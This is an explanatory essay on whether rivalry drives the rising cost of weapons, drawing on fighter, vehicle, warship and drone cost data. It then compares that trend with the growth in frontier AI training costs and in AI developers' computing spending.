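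Finland's defence ministry had estimated that the price of modern equipment doubled every seven years, or rose about 10 percent a year. Lehtonen and Anteroinen compared three Finnish wheeled armoured personnel carriers: the XA-180 ordered in 1984, the XA-203 of 1999 and the later XA-360. Using Swedish prices, they found that real unit cost had risen by about 9.5 percent a year, making the XA-360 roughly seven times as expensive as the XA-180. They then scored each vehicle on carrying capacity, mobility, protection and price, weighted equally. The XA-360 was 17 percent better at carrying troops, 27 percent better in mobility and about four times as good in protection. Overall it was 13 percent more cost-effective, so a rational buyer could choose it despite its price.

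The case shows that rising unit costs do not prove waste, but the 13 percent gain depends on the scoring. Price counts for only a quarter of the score, so even an enormous price increase can remove only part of it. If the other three improvements are simply averaged, the XA-360 is a little over twice as good for seven times the price, which is much worse value. It is the better buy only if its extra protection is worth far more than that average allows, which it might be against a better-armed enemy. By contrast, the newer XA-203 was 8 percent less cost-effective than the XA-180 because it cost more, carried fewer troops and could not swim.

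### How far can the trend be extended?

Malcolm Chalmers, the defence scholar who questioned the arms-race argument, thought the high growth rates were out of date. In 2009 he compared three troubled British projects with the equipment they replaced. In real terms, costs had risen 3.4 percent a year from the Tornado F3 to the Typhoon, 2.8 percent a year from the Type 42 destroyer to the Type 45, and 2.2 percent a year from the Trafalgar submarine to the Astute. He argued that if the costs of notoriously expensive projects had risen so slowly, those of other equipment were unlikely to have risen faster. Kirkpatrick replied that each comparison had only two observations, which cannot establish a trend, and that some of the costs were forecasts that could still rise.

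Norwegian fighter prices support Kirkpatrick's point about comparing two prices. Norway paid the equivalent of €12.8 million for an F-16 in 1980 and €143 million for an F-35 in 2013, both in 2007 prices. Lehtonen and Anteroinen calculate from this that real costs rose by 7.6 percent a year. If the comparison starts from a 2003 F-16 sale at €54.4 million, the rate is about 10 percent. The F-16's price more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2003, though the later sales may have included different equipment, spare parts and training. But Chalmers's figure for the Typhoon is close to the 3.1 percent annual rise from the Tornado to the Typhoon in the British data, so the recent slowdown does not depend only on his choice of prices.

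Hartley's *Rising Costs* (2020) gives a much higher figure. Hartley assembled a new dataset of British military aircraft, including fighters, bombers, transports, helicopters and trainers, and found that costs were still rising for almost every type. He concluded that Augustine's fourfold rise every ten years "might be an under-estimate". This is hard to reconcile with the Hunter and the Typhoon. At a fourfold nominal rise per decade, a fighter's price would have multiplied about 1,200 times between 1955 and 2006. The actual increase, after inflation, was 15.5-fold. British inflation would have had to average almost 9 percent a year to make up the difference, and the actual rate was well below that. Costs may have risen faster for other types of aircraft.

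Johnstone tested Augustine's forecast on the American fighters that followed it, the F/A-18E/F, the F-22 and the F-35. Augustine's trend line implied that a fighter would cost $6.24 billion in 2019, but the actual price was $146 million. Since 1980, fighter costs have grown by about 4 percent a year in nominal terms, one and a half times the rate of inflation, so real growth was little more than 1 percent. (Johnstone's conclusion describes the 4 percent as growth beyond inflation, but his calculation uses nominal prices.) His estimates for a 30,000-pound fighter imply a smaller slowdown, from real growth of 5.5 percent a year between the first and fourth generations to 2.4 percent between the fourth and fifth. Growth slowed on both measures, and a single fighter will not take up the whole defence budget in 2054.

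F-35 prices have recently started rising again. In September 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Each F-35 Variant Really Costs Right Now* reported that the F-35A would cost $92.0 million in its newest production batches, up from $82.5 million in the previous ones. This flyaway cost covers the finished aircraft, including its engine and radar, but not its development. Production experience ought to make aircraft cheaper, and more than 1,200 F-35s were in operation by then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had said the price per jet was rising more slowly than inflation, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots*. But an August 2026 Pentagon report shows the F-35A's cost up 7.3 percent since 2023 even in constant 2012 dollars, so inflation explains at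 most part of the increase. The Pentagon also blames material costs, a new radar and other upgrades.

A rise of 11.5 percent between batches is weak evidence about the long run, and the price depends heavily on the definition of unit cost. The F-35 is listed at $92 million in this series and at $140 million in CSIS's. Johnstone likewise criticized Augustine for never specifying which kind of unit cost he had plotted.

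The planned sixth-generation fighter is now Boeing's F-47. Air Data News' *Trump administration sets aside $5 billion for Boeing F-47 sixth-generation fighter* still puts its price at around $300 million, with at least 185 planned. That price could change a great deal before any enter service, and it excludes most of the money spent so far. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What the F-47's Projected Budget Suggests About Its Development*, the Air Force put nearly $3.5 billion into development in fiscal 2026, asked for more than $5 billion for 2027 and expects to spend nearly $5.3 billion in 2028. Spread over 185 aircraft, those three years of development alone would add about $75 million to the cost of each.

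## Was rivalry the reason weapons costs rose?

The cost of fighter aircraft rose for decades in real terms, and much of the extra money bought better aircraft. Rivalry between states could explain the increase, but so could engineers who like new technology, or suppliers who face too little competition. If rivalry was the main cause, costs should have risen fastest for equipment whose usefulness depends most on outperforming an enemy's, and the rise should have slowed when the Cold War ended.

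### From fighters to uniforms

Hove and Lillekvelland collected about 280 prices for ten types of military equipment and estimated how much faster than general inflation each type's unit cost rose. They then repeated the estimate for eight of the types, holding constant the number produced and features such as weight, range and speed.

| | Growth per year | Growth per year after controls |
|---|---|---|
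| Transport aircraft | 7.4 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Fighter aircraft | 7.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 5.2 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Artillery vehicles | 4.5 percent | |
| Submarines | 4.5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Fast attack craft | 3.6 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Helicopters | 2.5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Frigates | 2.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Main battle tanks | 2.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
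| Small arms | 1.2 percent | |

Fighters and small arms fit the prediction. At 7.0 percent a year, a fighter's cost rises tenfold in 34 years, while a rifle's, at 1.2 percent, takes 193 years to rise as much. In the earlier results that Hove and Lillekvelland compile, the cost of ammunition also rose by 1.2 percent a year. Uniforms, whose warmth doesn't depend on what the enemy wears, got cheaper by 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2010, according to a Swedish study they include.

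The world-record football transfer fee followed a similar trend, rising by 6.7 percent a year in real terms over more than a century, almost as fast as the cost of a fighter. Football has no procurement bureaucracy or arms industry that could explain the increase. But football became a much bigger business over the same period, and richer clubs can bid more for the same player.

Rivalry doesn't easily explain the cost of transport aircraft, which rose faster than that of fighters even though transports don't fight each other. Hove and Lillekvelland point to size as an explanation. Transports grew enormously after the 1940s, and models still vary widely. A 1985 C-5 Galaxy carries more than six times the load of a modern C-130J. Controlling for size and other features removes more than half of the cost growth. The remaining 3.1 percent is still higher than the figure for submarines or tanks,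 which rank-seeking does not predict.

American prices fit the rivalry explanation even less well. According to Hove and Lillekvelland, *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008), by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Defense Department, found growth of 10.8 percent a year for cargo aircraft and 9.1 percent for trainers, but only 7.6 percent for fighters. If rivalry drove the increases, fighter prices should have risen faster than those of trainers, which never meet the enemy. These rates include inflation, and the types may cover different periods, so the order could partly reflect when the Pentagon bought each one. (Hove and Lillekvelland give this as the reason that patrol aircraft came top, at 11.6 percent.) Philip Pugh's British figures from 1986 show fighters rising faster than trainers, at 10 percent a year against 3 percent after inflation.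 RAND's ship figures, however, also fit the rivalry explanation poorly. Davies and colleagues adjusted them for inflation and got 6.3 percent a year for amphibious ships, which carry troops and landing craft, and 5.3 percent for attack submarines.

Another weakness of comparing fighters with rifles is that countries build the fewest units of the equipment that most needs to be the best, and short production runs raise costs by themselves. An earlier Norwegian study sorted weapons by how much they need to be the best and how many are built. The table below groups Hove and Lillekvelland's growth rates, before controls, into that study's categories.

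| | Being the best matters moderately | Being the best matters a lot | Being the best matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long production runs | Small arms 1.2 | | |
| Medium runs | Helicopters 2.5 | Transport aircraft 7.4 | Tanks 2.1, infantry fighting vehicles 5.2 |
| Short runs | Fast attack craft 3.6 | Submarines 4.5 | Fighters 7.0, frigates 2.4 |

No weapon in the table combines long production runs with a strong need to be the best, so the gap between fighters and rifles could come from either run length or the need to be the best. Among weapons with short runs, average cost growth rises from 3.6 to 4.5 to 4.7 percent as rank becomes more important, a weak effect. Among those with medium runs, there is no steady pattern. Tanks are in the same column as fighters, yet their cost grew less than a third as fast.

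Much of this could be noise. Hove and Lillekvelland took prices from public sources that rarely specify which costs the prices include, and they do not report margins of error because they don't trust them. Their six statistical methods gave controlled growth rates of 3.7 to 4.5 percent for fighters, but minus 1.7 to plus 2.1 percent for tanks.

The controlled rates may still include growth caused by rivalry. Rivalry is supposed to raise costs by making countries demand better performance and then buy fewer copies. The controls remove both effects, but they leave out stealth, which raises the controlled rates. For fighters, the controls account for 3.1 of the 7.0 percentage points of growth, and rivalry could have caused some of those points and some of the remaining 3.9.

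### Before and after the Cold War

Davies and colleagues compared British weapons costs before and after about 1990. The real unit cost of combat aircraft rose by 5.8 percent a year between 1955 and 1988 and by 4.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2008, a difference that was not statistically significant. For frigates the rate fell significantly, from 4.4 to 3.7 percent, but frigate costs had already begun to fall in the 1980s. There was no difference for tanks.

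The test is weak because weapons take a long time to develop. Britain's "post-Cold War" aircraft include late versions of the Tornado, a Cold War design, and the Typhoon, which entered service in 2006 but has origins going back to 1979. The newer frigates also originated in the Cold War. Davies and colleagues also question whether the rivalry had eased at all, since Britain still wanted the Typhoon to be at the cutting edge.

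American evidence suggests a larger slowdown. Eskew's *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* (2000) examined 17 fighter and attack aircraft first delivered between 1950 and 1980. Their real cost rose by 5 percent a year, or 3.3 percent after he adjusted for weight, speed and production rate. His equation predicted that the F/A-18E/F, a navy fighter first delivered in 1998, would cost $65 million in 1990 prices, but the official figure was about $49 million.

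Eskew notes that lowering the growth rate from 3.3 to 3.0 percent would close the gap, and he regards such a small change as noise. But his equation counts years from 1900, so the lower rate also cuts the predicted cost of an aircraft from 1950 by about 14 percent. If growth slowed only after 1980, it would have had to drop to about 1.7 percent a year to close the gap, which would be a big change. Still, the $49 million lies within the equation's 90 percent confidence interval, and the programme began in 1987, before the Berlin Wall fell.

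Cost growth also slowed for warships. Davies and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study that found the cost of American surface warships rose 9 percent a year between 1961 and 2002 but only 3.4 percent a year between 1990 and 2004. Inflation was lower in the second period, and after a rough correction for it, costs rose about 4 percent a year in the first period and 1 percent in the second. RAND did not explain the slowdown, and the second period includes ships that the navy had ordered during the Cold War.

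The biggest slowdown in the growth of fighter costs came much earlier. Hove and Lillekvelland found that costs grew around 10 percent a year until 1960 and around 4 percent afterwards. They suggest that relations between the superpowers were calmer from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. That may have slowed cost growth, but the years before 1960 also included the one-time change from propellers to jets. Another possible reason they give is that once a weapon is so expensive that a country can afford only a handful, the country may buy something cheaper or give up that kind of weapon, as Denmark did with its submarines.

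*Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a news article on the RAND aircraft study, reported that no other military had aircraft to match those of the United States, yet manufacturers kept pushing the technology. This is hard to explain as a simple arms race, because a country far ahead of its rivals has less reason to spend. The Pentagon may have been guarding against future rivals, since a fighter stays in service for decades. Or costs may have kept rising for reasons that no longer depended on having a rival.

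### What the extra money bought

RAND divided the causes of rising aircraft costs into two groups. Economy-driven factors, such as wages and the prices of materials and equipment, are outside the armed forces' control. Customer-driven factors come from what the armed forces ask for, above all better performance.

RAND examined the rise in cost from the F-15A of 1975 to the F-22A of 2005. Hove and Lillekvelland report that economy-driven factors, such as wages and materials, added about 3.5 percent a year, less than some measures of inflation over the same period. These factors therefore explain little or none of the increase in real terms. Hourly labour costs rose a lot, but workers also became more productive. Prices for most materials and equipment kept pace with inflation, apart from special metals and avionics (aircraft electronics).

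Customers asked for far more complicated aircraft. According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, an F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems and software managed 40 percent of its functions, while the F-35 has 130 subsystems and software manages more than 90 percent. Hove and Lillekvelland give an older example of added capability raising costs. In 1978 dollars, a basic fighter radar with a range of 15 nautical miles cost $100,000, one with a range of 40 miles that could also guide weapons cost $300,000, and one with a range of 100 miles that resisted jamming cost $600,000.

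Costs also tend to change little when a design stays the same. RAND found that warship costs within a generation were fairly stable in periods without upgrades and rose mainly when navies added capabilities. But for ships as a whole, economy-driven factors accounted for about half of the nominal cost increase, so the customer's choices mattered less than they did for the F-22.

Customers can demand more for reasons other than rivalry. RAND lists demand for stealth and for lighter airframes among the main causes of rising aircraft costs. The demand for stealth clearly comes from rivalry, since aircraft need it to hide from an enemy's radar. Some of the other cost increases come from regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health.

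CSIS doubts that complexity adequately explains the rise in weapons costs. It cites a 2009 study by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously at almost no extra cost per unit. This shows that better technology doesn't have to cost more, but it doesn't explain why armed forces kept choosing versions that did. Rivalry is one possible reason, as Hove and Lillekvelland's television example illustrates.

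Hartley describes a different reason for the same choice. Officials and officers may try to maximise their budgets, and engineers may value advanced technology for its own sake. He finds this explanation attractive but says it needs much more testing. Customers would keep asking for more under either this explanation or rivalry. But engineers who love new technology would also want it in trainers and transports, whereas a country worried about an enemy would spend most on fighters. RAND's aircraft figures fit the engineers' preference for technology better, while Pugh's figures fit rivalry better.

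### Small orders and few suppliers

The American armed forces bought 193 fighters in 1975, 300 in 1985, 24 in 1995 and 66 in 2005. Smaller orders raise unit costs, and Eskew estimated that doubling an aircraft's annual production rate cuts its unit cost by about 25 percent. If the whole fall from 300 to 66 had been in orders for a single type, his equation implies that its unit cost would have risen by about 80 percent, or 3 percent a year for 20 years. The real effect was smaller, because the 1985 orders covered more types and production of each fell by less.

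Small orders seem to explain a large part of the real rise in fighter costs, but the journalist Sandra Erwin reported that RAND rejected them as the explanation for rising aircraft costs in general. The timing supports RAND at least for 1975 to 1985, when orders grew, which should have pushed unit costs down. The long-run rise had begun decades earlier. Small orders are also partly a result of high prices, as in the production loop that Kirkpatrick and Pugh described.

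Mergers have a similar problem as an explanation for rising costs. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving the United States with two makers of fighters. Fewer suppliers can charge more. But Hove and Lillekvelland note that market power explains a rising price only if that power keeps growing. If it stays constant, the price is high but doesn't keep rising. Fighter costs rose fastest before 1960, when many more firms built fighters, and the available American evidence suggests that costs grew more slowly after the mergers than before them.

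Political protection helps to explain why expensive programmes survive. In 1980 Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, described how promoters overstate a weapon's abilities and understate its problems until the government has adopted it, then spread the contracts over as many congressional districts as possible to make cancelling it painful. CSIS sees the same pressure to spread money and jobs today. Political protection could well have added to costs, but nobody has measured by how much, and it would have had to grow steadily stronger to produce a steady rise.

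### Falcon 9

CSIS also blames cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee, leaving the supplier little reason to economise. Its main evidence is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX spent about $400 million developing it and the smaller Falcon 1 that preceded it, before the Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. Under NASA's standard cost model, developing the Falcon 9 alone would have cost $3.977 billion with the agency's usual approach and $1.7 billion with a more commercial one.

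The tenfold gap is misleading. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) shows that it came from preliminary information. NASA staff later visited SpaceX and learned, among other things, that the rocket reused more of the Falcon 1 and more off-the-shelf parts than they had assumed, and that the model had assigned some of the rocket's weight to the wrong categories. With corrected inputs and two test rockets instead of one, the model's estimate was $1.383 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one.

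The corrected estimates still differ by $939 million. About $483 million of this is the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. The other $457 million or so comes from the model's assumptions that a fixed-price project has stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight, and that a cost-plus project has the opposite.

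The close match between $443 million and what SpaceX spent only modestly supports the model, because NASA revised the inputs after seeing how SpaceX worked. NASA did no detailed analysis of the difference. SpaceX attributed it to its small workforce, its heavily used facilities and doing work itself, since it reckoned that a dollar of subcontracted work really cost three to five dollars.

Even so, a threefold difference in cost shows how much the way a government buys can add to the price of an aerospace project. It does less to explain decades of growth. Davies and colleagues found that the cost of British combat aircraft rose 5.8 percent a year, a rate at which costs triple in about 20 years. Switching from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts might undo 20 years of growth once, but costs would start rising again from the lower level if each new fighter still had to beat a better enemy.

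### Cheap aircraft and drones

The US Air Force is trying to avoid the trend of rising costs with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that it wants to buy in the thousands. When CSIS updated Augustine's data, the estimated price was $25 million to $30 million each, about a tenth of the $300 million then expected for a crewed fighter. But an earlier programme that led to these aircraft had aimed for $3 million, so the price of a "low-cost" uncrewed aircraft had risen about ninefold in eight years.

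Part of that increase may not be real growth, since it is measured from an optimistic target to an estimate for a different, more capable aircraft. CSIS worries that the Pentagon will again pursue performance regardless of cost. Hartley thinks drones may cost as much as modern combat aircraft by the time they can replace those aircraft. If so, switching to a new type of weapon would lower costs for a while, but the causes of rising costs would remain.

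Rivalry can lower the price of an existing weapon, however, as it did in the Second World War. Between the start and end of the production contracts that Hartley examined, the real unit cost of the Hurricane fighter fell by 43 percent, the Mosquito light bomber by 34 percent, and the Spitfire by 26 percent. Factories built more than 10,000 Spitfires under the Spitfire contract alone. Britain's desperate need for aircraft led to long production runs, which made each plane cheaper.

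The airframe of a next-generation fighter, the jet-powered Meteor, cost almost five times as much in real terms in 1946 as a Spitfire's had in 1940. But the Meteor's production cost fell by three-quarters, and if its price fell by the same proportion, a late Meteor cost only about a fifth more than the 1940 Spitfire. Some of the jump between generations in such figures therefore reflects the higher cost of early production.

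A similar logic may apply to the drones that armies now use in large numbers. In *Rethinking Augustine's Law*, Brauer, Hartley and Markowski (2021) describe a battlefield that relies increasingly on small, cheap, expendable systems that are linked electronically and can act largely on their own. The war in Ukraine is the largest example. By most public estimates in 2025, the one-way attack drones Russia launched at Ukrainian targets cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the small interceptor drones Ukraine used against them cost a few thousand.

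These prices come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether rivalry made a given drone cheaper or more expensive. They do show that intense rivalry can favour a cheap weapon over the best one available. An attack drone succeeds if it gets through, but it can also succeed by using up a defence that costs more than the drone, so a low price is part of what makes it a better weapon. But each side still has reason to add speed, range or resistance to jamming, and each addition costs money.

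### How much of the rise was due to rivalry?

Small arms give a rough baseline because having the best rifle matters less than having the best fighter aircraft. The real cost of small arms rose by 1.2 percent a year and that of fighters by 7.0 percent, so at most about 5.8 percentage points of the yearly rise in fighter costs are specific to fighters. Rivalry, short production runs, weak competition among suppliers and a preference for new technology all contributed to that difference, but the weapons data don't show how much each contributed.

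Rivalry is still the best explanation for why weapons costs kept rising. Mergers came too late to explain the rise, cost-plus contracts explain high prices better than rising ones, and small orders are partly a result of high prices. None of these explains why an air force would want each aircraft to be stealthier than the last. But costs also rose for transports and trainers, so rivalry was probably not the only cause, and there is too little evidence from after the Cold War to show that costs would stop rising without it.

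## Is it getting costlier to build the best AI?

By most published estimates, the cost of training a leading AI model rises tenfold in two to four years. A fighter's real unit cost takes about 40 years to rise that much, at the rate British combat aircraft followed after 1955. The AI training estimates are now in some doubt, because Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had been overstating the computation behind its models. Anthropic's total spending on computing is better documented and has been growing about fourfold a year.

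### What a developer pays for

Developers do many smaller training runs before the final one to test new methods and settle the model's design, and many of these runs produce nothing useful. Every run uses chips, servers, networks and electricity, which developers pay for directly if they own the hardware and through the rental price if they don't. They also have to pay their researchers.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs for up to 45 models. For OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff were the largest items, at tens of millions of dollars each, while other server components made up 15 to 22 percent of the cost. Electricity is a much smaller expense. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so ten years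 of operation costs less than a quarter as much as construction.

Epoch AI has also broken down the yearly spending of three developers: MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published their accounts when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its own projections and are rougher.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
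|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

All three spent more on computing for research and training than on computing for customers. Z.ai's research computing alone cost nearly seven times its revenue.

### How outsiders estimate the cost of a training run

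Developers usually keep the cost of a run secret, so outsiders work it out from the amount of computation:

cost = (operations in the run ÷ operations a chip completes per hour) × cost of a chip-hour.

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, each chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for three months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

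A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the run still uses up part of their working life. Amortising charges the run for that part only. As an illustration, if a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and last four years, each hour costs $1.14. Adding ten cents an hour for electricity brings the cost of the same run to $86 million. Epoch AI includes the server by dividing the price of an eight-chip machine by eight.

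Using cloud rental prices instead of amortised hardware costs changes the estimated cost of training more than it changes the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, compared with 2.5 using cloud rental prices. The rate rose to about 3 when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate because Google doesn't sell them. These rates exclude the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

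Epoch AI's dashboard puts current cost growth at 3.5-fold a year but doesn't give a start date or list the costs included. The figure probably describes the computing cost of large training runs in the 2020s, because two other figures on the same page imply a similar rate. The computation used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

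Other measures have risen more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The paper gives two explanations for the gap between this and the 2.4-fold rate. One is that training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, so each run used up more of a machine's life. The other, the rising cost of staff, can't explain the gap because the 2.4-fold rate excludes staff. Using Epoch's estimates in 2023 dollars, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the most expensive run on record as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, or about a doubling each year.

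| | Period | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run so far | 2023–2026 | about 2-fold | 3.3 |
| Hardware of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 3.6 |
| Final training run, hardware and energy | 2016–2024 | 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's current rate for training | probably since 2020 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Unit cost of British combat aircraft | 1955–2011 | 5.8 percent | about 40 |

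Even the slowest-growing AI cost series rises more than ten times as fast as fighter costs did. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because training is a one-time expense, more like developing an aircraft than building one copy of it. It also compares about ten years of a young industry with fifty years of an older one, and fighter costs also rose fastest in their early decades.

In 2024 Cottier told TIME that the trend pointed to billion-dollar training runs by 2027, "maybe sooner". By July 2026 the highest estimates in Poleg's series were still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

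### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. He credited most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less computation, but still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

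Epoch AI's dashboard gives nearly the opposite account, describing AI progress as "dominated by scale". Outsiders commonly estimate that training GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that figure grew fivefold each year, the leading models of early 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷, at least 25 times the computation that Anthropic used for most of its models.

The difference in cost is just as large. A run of 10²⁶ operations is five times the size of GPT-4's, but if chips gave 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year, it would cost only about one and a half times as much after three years. If the cost had instead grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen 43-fold over the same period.

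Kaplan's statement covers most of one company's models, whereas Epoch's trend describes the largest runs across the industry. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, used more computation. He guesses that the next one, larger than Fable, may take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If he is right, the cost of the largest runs may still be rising steeply while good models slightly below that scale stay cheap to train.

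Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI, for its part, has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Kaplan's statement is good evidence against applying the 3.5-fold rate to every leading model, but weaker evidence about the single most expensive run each year.

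Nesov's revisions show how much guesswork goes into such estimates. He had inferred that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, but lowered this to about 25,000 after the disclosure. Estimating is difficult partly because operations vary in precision. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and outsiders often don't know which a developer used.

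Progress from algorithms is also hard to separate from progress from computation. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson explains that many improved methods help only in large runs. In his hypothetical example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that adopted the method while scaling up would get a gain that neither step could produce alone.

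### Why total spending can still climb

Better algorithms are cheap to use once found, but finding them takes experiments and staff. On the illustrative prices above, ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1.4 billion at cloud rates, while Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. Even if its final runs stayed small, the cost of producing a frontier model would include the experiments that made small runs possible, and on Kaplan's account, developers have every reason to run more of those experiments.

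Anthropic's total computing bill has grown much faster than its disclosed training runs would suggest. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

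Some of the increase comes from more expensive computing. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to short-term contracts that cost significantly more than long-term ones, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news item. The hourly price of renting GPUs had already risen about 30 percent by May. Rents can rise even as chips improve every year, if demand grows faster than supply.

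Developers also commit to spending years ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments in a November filing with the US securities regulator. Nearly all of it is for computing capacity, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing included another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside the total.

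These sums imply slower growth than the recent trend. The amount due by the end of 2030 averages a little over $100 billion a year, less than three times Anthropic's current rate of spending. If the company's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would use up all $451.6 billion in about two years. So either Anthropic will sign many more contracts or its spending will grow more slowly.

The supply of chips may force a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Each dollar bought 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, so spending on chips must have risen by about 70 percent a year, which matches the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. Total installed capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*,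 though the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

A few developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year from a 20 percent share while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world in less than four years.

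After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to spend about 2.7 times more each year. From the starting point Epoch AI suggests, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would have to reach about $19 trillion by 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present output. Money is already getting tighter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, and in June Epoch AI projected that their spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

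### Rivalry or revenue?

Expected revenue and rivalry are hard to separate as causes of higher spending, because rivals compete largely for that revenue and spend more when they expect more of it. It is more useful to compare them with a developer that had no close competitors. That developer would still buy chips to serve paying customers, and would still do research if better models brought in more money, but it would have less reason to hurry.

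Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers explain a great deal. In 2025 about 40 percent of its computing bill went on inference, which it sold for more than the computing cost. Its revenue then grew faster than its bill. Computing cost about one and a half times its revenue in 2025 but only 58 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026. A race financed only by hopeful investors would not look like this. (The ratio did worsen from 48 percent in the second quarter, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had gone back to an operating loss.)

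In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic, a rival developer of leading models, for up to $15 billion a year. Military rivals would be unlikely to make a similar deal with their best weapons. xAI apparently valued the income more than the computing advantage it gave up, although it was also building a much larger centre.

Other evidence points to rivalry. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes the race to a lack of lasting advantages, since any laboratory can overtake another and each has to keep proving that it leads. According to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI has told investors that its larger supply of computing is an advantage over Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier criticised unnamed competitors for "YOLO-ing" and taking too much risk, and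 said his company was spending somewhat less than some of them. Kim argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and will suffer for it. The expensive short-term contracts support him, but the problem arose because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, not because a rival had a better model.

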